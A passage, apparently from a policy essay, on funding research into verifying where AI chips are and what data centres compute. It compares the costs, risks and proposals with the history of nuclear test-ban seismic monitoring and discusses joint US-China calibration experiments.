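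Human inspections could help in the meantime. Fist has estimated that about 10,000 a year would give 90 per cent confidence that the world's 20 million or so AI chips are where they should be. By the same account, the IAEA makes about 3,000 a year. Its safeguards budget of roughly €150 million works out at €50,000 per inspection, including laboratories and equipment. At that rate, 10,000 AI inspections would cost €500 million a year, more than the research programme in the example, and would show only where the chips were. Location checks over the internet could replace some visits. The comparison suggests that research on cheaper monitoring could pay for itself even if governments settled for a crude limit.

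Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Fist estimates that fewer than 50 people work on the engineering. Thousands elsewhere have relevant skills, such as testing whether a chip can resist tampering, and Vela suggests that money can attract people to a small field. In the late 1950s only a few dozen institutions worldwide practised seismology, and Vela's funding turned it into a modern quantitative science. But that took more than a decade, and some of the spending achieved little. Engineers planned to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for one small test explosion, but by 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it.

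Steady funding may matter as much as the total. The agency's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975. In the 1990s the US Air Force ran a university programme whose budget was in doubt every year, and the National Research Council reports that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. An engineer earning a large salary at an AI company is unlikely to leave for a one-year grant.

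Companies might also develop the tools without public money. Milton suggests that every AI data centre may eventually contain verification technology, which could make its suppliers very valuable. If investors believed that, governments would have less reason to pay. But commercial customers like Lucid's need simpler tools, such as location checks, so governments would probably still have to pay for protection against a hostile state.

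Governments could also create demand for monitoring features without giving grants. Fist proposes that the United States allow exports of advanced chips to more countries if the chips have these features, which would give chip makers a commercial reason to build them in. But Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust a feature that American law had required for American purposes.

### Could the research do harm?

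A device that shows a foreign inspector what a data centre is doing could show a domestic government the same thing. Officials might start by looking for forbidden training and later use the records to watch companies, universities or political opponents. Fist replies that verification would cover a small number of huge data centres, not people's own computers. This eases the concern about personal computers more than the concern about cloud companies, which hold people's messages and documents in those same data centres.

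The tools could also concentrate power. By Fist's figures, Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those, and large American cloud companies use around 70 per cent. Fist sees this concentration as an advantage, because a few companies could spread a design change everywhere. But a government that controlled those companies could deny computing to anybody it disliked.

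Research funders can reduce these dangers by favouring devices that record evidence but can't switch off a chip, that release only yes-or-no answers, and that have public designs. Making privacy easier to protect also makes more agreements possible, as in the earlier payoff model. But a funder can't stop a later government from changing the device, so the risk remains even if the research goes well.

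Research could also become an excuse for delay, because politicians who don't want a limit can always ask for another study. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban did this throughout the 1980s by exaggerating uncertainties about American measurements of Soviet explosions. The joint experiment of 1988 helped settle the technical dispute, and the Senate approved the 1974 treaty in 1990. Even then, the George H. W. Bush administration wanted an undefined trial period before it would consider any further restriction. In the 14 years between the treaty's effective date and its ratification, the United States carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278.

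Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either, since Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted testing to end. But their account fits the almost thirty years that passed between adequate monitoring and a full treaty. Governments could make such delay more embarrassing by publishing a pass mark in advance, such as the share of disguised training runs that a monitor must catch and how often it may wrongly flag an honest operator. They could still refuse to sign an agreement after a monitor passed.

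Advocates of more spending also have interests. Milton's company would be a natural candidate for British grants. The Institute for Progress thanks Milton and Baker for comments on its proposals, so the American and British cases are less independent than they look. Opponents and government agencies can be just as biased. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, announced that instruments had detected the Rainier explosion from no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, an American who joined the test-ban negotiations in 1974 recalls that two people who seemed determined to prevent a full ban controlled nearly all the information on estimating the size of Soviet explosions.

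A funder should pay for attempts to defeat verification tools separately from developing them, and publish the results. This would protect against salesmen who exaggerate what their devices can do and officials who would prefer the devices to fail.

### What the money could buy

The Institute for Progress has the most detailed list of proposals. Several have no published cost, and the prices it gives for testbeds cover only hardware.

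| Proposal | What it would teach | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of government, industry and donors | Which claims negotiators want to check, and by when | None |
| Shared hardware testbeds | Whether a device works on real AI chips | From over $3 million for one large system to tens of millions for an ideal cluster |
| Small prizes | Whether outsiders can solve narrow, well-defined problems | None |
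| Adversarial contest | How often a determined cheat beats a complete system | None |
| Verifiable data centre | Whether all the parts work together at an acceptable cost | None |
| DARPA and National Science Foundation (NSF) programmes | Whether risky ideas and basic science can lead to prototypes | None |
| British government team | Whether a state's own experts can defeat existing pilots | £10 million for a first project |
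| Joint US–Chinese experiments | Whether each side accepts the other's measurements | None |

The consortium would bring together the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AI companies and donors. It would choose the properties to verify, set deadlines, award grants and advise diplomats. The institute separately wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year for all its work, of which verification would be only a part. Someone needs to choose the properties, because engineers can't tell whether a monitor is good enough until they know which rule it must enforce. But the companies would help write the test, and inspectors would one day check those same companies. An independent chair, and attackers whom the companies didn't pay, would make the results easier to believe.

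Prizes could start fastest, because a US law already lets federal agencies run competitions with private money. The sponsor pays only if somebody succeeds. The Institute for Progress suggests prizes for recognising the type of work from chip readings and for speeding up cryptographic proofs. But entrants in these small competitions would get no hardware or money in advance, so the prizes would mostly attract people who already had both. Prizes also reward solving the problem as stated, and a monitor that recognises a fixed set of recorded workloads may fail when someone disguises a workload in a new way.

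The adversarial contest would deal with that weakness. Each team would receive a cluster using less than one megawatt, fit its own monitors and sign mock agreements with the others. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that a rival had broken one. The contest would measure how often a complete system misses cheating and how often it flags an honest operator as cheating, which is the evidence the field most lacks.

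At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, each of the contest's one-megawatt clusters would hold about 700 chips, or 90 eight-chip servers. If each server cost $300,000, a cluster would cost about $27 million, and four would cost more than $100 million. The institute hopes that industry will donate the hardware. A first round with one rack per team could test many of the same attacks for far less, though it would not show whether false alarms become unmanageable at scale.

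A verifiable data centre would be the most expensive of these projects and should probably come last. Building it would show whether monitors interfere with one another and how much they slow down ordinary work. The nearest published price is RAND's estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a large version of the hacker-resistant data centre described earlier. If engineers built a verifiable data centre that size before anyone had tried to break its parts, they could spend a lot of money on a facility with flaws that earlier tests could have found.

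The DARPA and NSF programmes would suit work that cannot be specified as a contest. DARPA would pay for complete prototypes that protect companies' secrets, and the NSF would fund the science behind them. DARPA can also bring in people with military security experience, but its involvement might make Chinese officials less willing to accept a device from the programme.

The British proposal is cheaper and could produce findings sooner. AISI would begin by reviewing and attacking pilots such as Amodo's. This work would need staff time but no outside grants. AISI would then start its own verification team, fund other groups and host experiments with foreign governments in 2027. Milton says a £10 million (about $13 million) project would immediately put Britain in the lead.

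Milton also claims that Britain could gain an important source of international leverage "within just a few weeks". Britain could assemble a team and announce a programme in that time, but developing the tools would take far longer. AISI's more solid advantage is its access to experts at the National Cyber Security Centre, who understand how governments attack computers. But the centre is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, so China is unlikely to regard its approval as neutral. Egan wants experts from a wider group of countries to check the tools, so that neither Washington nor Beijing can declare the results it prefers.

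Governments have taken some related steps since August 2026, including the US–China dialogue, the European institute's support for Lucid's testbed and the progress of the Chip Security Act through Congress. Of these, the testbed is closest to a proposal in the table. The Institute for Progress wants the United States and China to discuss in their dialogue which tools each would accept and whether they or a third party should do the checking.

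### Working with China

Even a well-tested American or British monitor might fail on Chinese equipment. Nuclear scientists had a similar problem measuring underground tests, because seismic waves travel more strongly through the rock under some test sites than others, so the same bomb can look larger at one site than at another. When American scientists used their formula for Nevada on an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons. To measure Soviet tests accurately, they needed results from Soviet explosions of known size. The American and Soviet governments had agreed in the 1970s to exchange such data once they ratified the treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons, but ratification stalled and they didn't exchange the data until June 1988.

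Power monitors for AI may need similar calibration, because researchers have so far trained them mostly on Nvidia chips, and a training run on Huawei chips could look different. The two countries could calibrate the monitors in a joint experiment modelled on the 1988 one. They could use models that anyone can download, so that neither would reveal a secret model. If they shared the power readings before negotiating a treaty, they would avoid a delay like that of the 1970s and 1980s.

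Joint experiments would also carry risks. Engineers who learn exactly how a monitor works also learn how to fool it. A visiting team could use the project as cover for spying, and American export rules might stop it from bringing the equipment it needed. The two sides could keep commercial models and unreleased chips out of the experiment, but they would learn less about the sites that matter most.

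Scientists from rival powers might disagree for national reasons as well as technical ones. Barth (1998), in *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations*, describes a conference in the late 1950s at which American and Soviet scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and data. In 1959 the Soviet side rejected new measurements from Nevada because the Americans had not used the instrument models agreed the year before, although the Americans said that theirs had performed better. A working group met that year to resolve the dispute, but it reached no joint conclusion and attached three separate national statements to its report.

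American and Chinese engineers could avoid some of this by agreeing on the instruments, the analysis and the pass mark before seeing any data. They should also agree from the start that both sides will try to cheat, so that nobody mistakes an attack on the monitor for bad faith. Each side would probably keep its best attacks secret in case it needed them later. A joint test could therefore show that a monitor works against the methods both sides are willing to reveal, but each government would still have to test it privately against the methods it held back.

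Such work can begin without an official programme. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a conference in London suggested placing sealed automatic stations on each other's territory to record earthquakes and explosions. Within months the Soviet government had adopted the idea and offered to let foreigners help install the stations. When the talks ended in January 1963, the United States was asking for seven stations and the Soviet Union would accept three.
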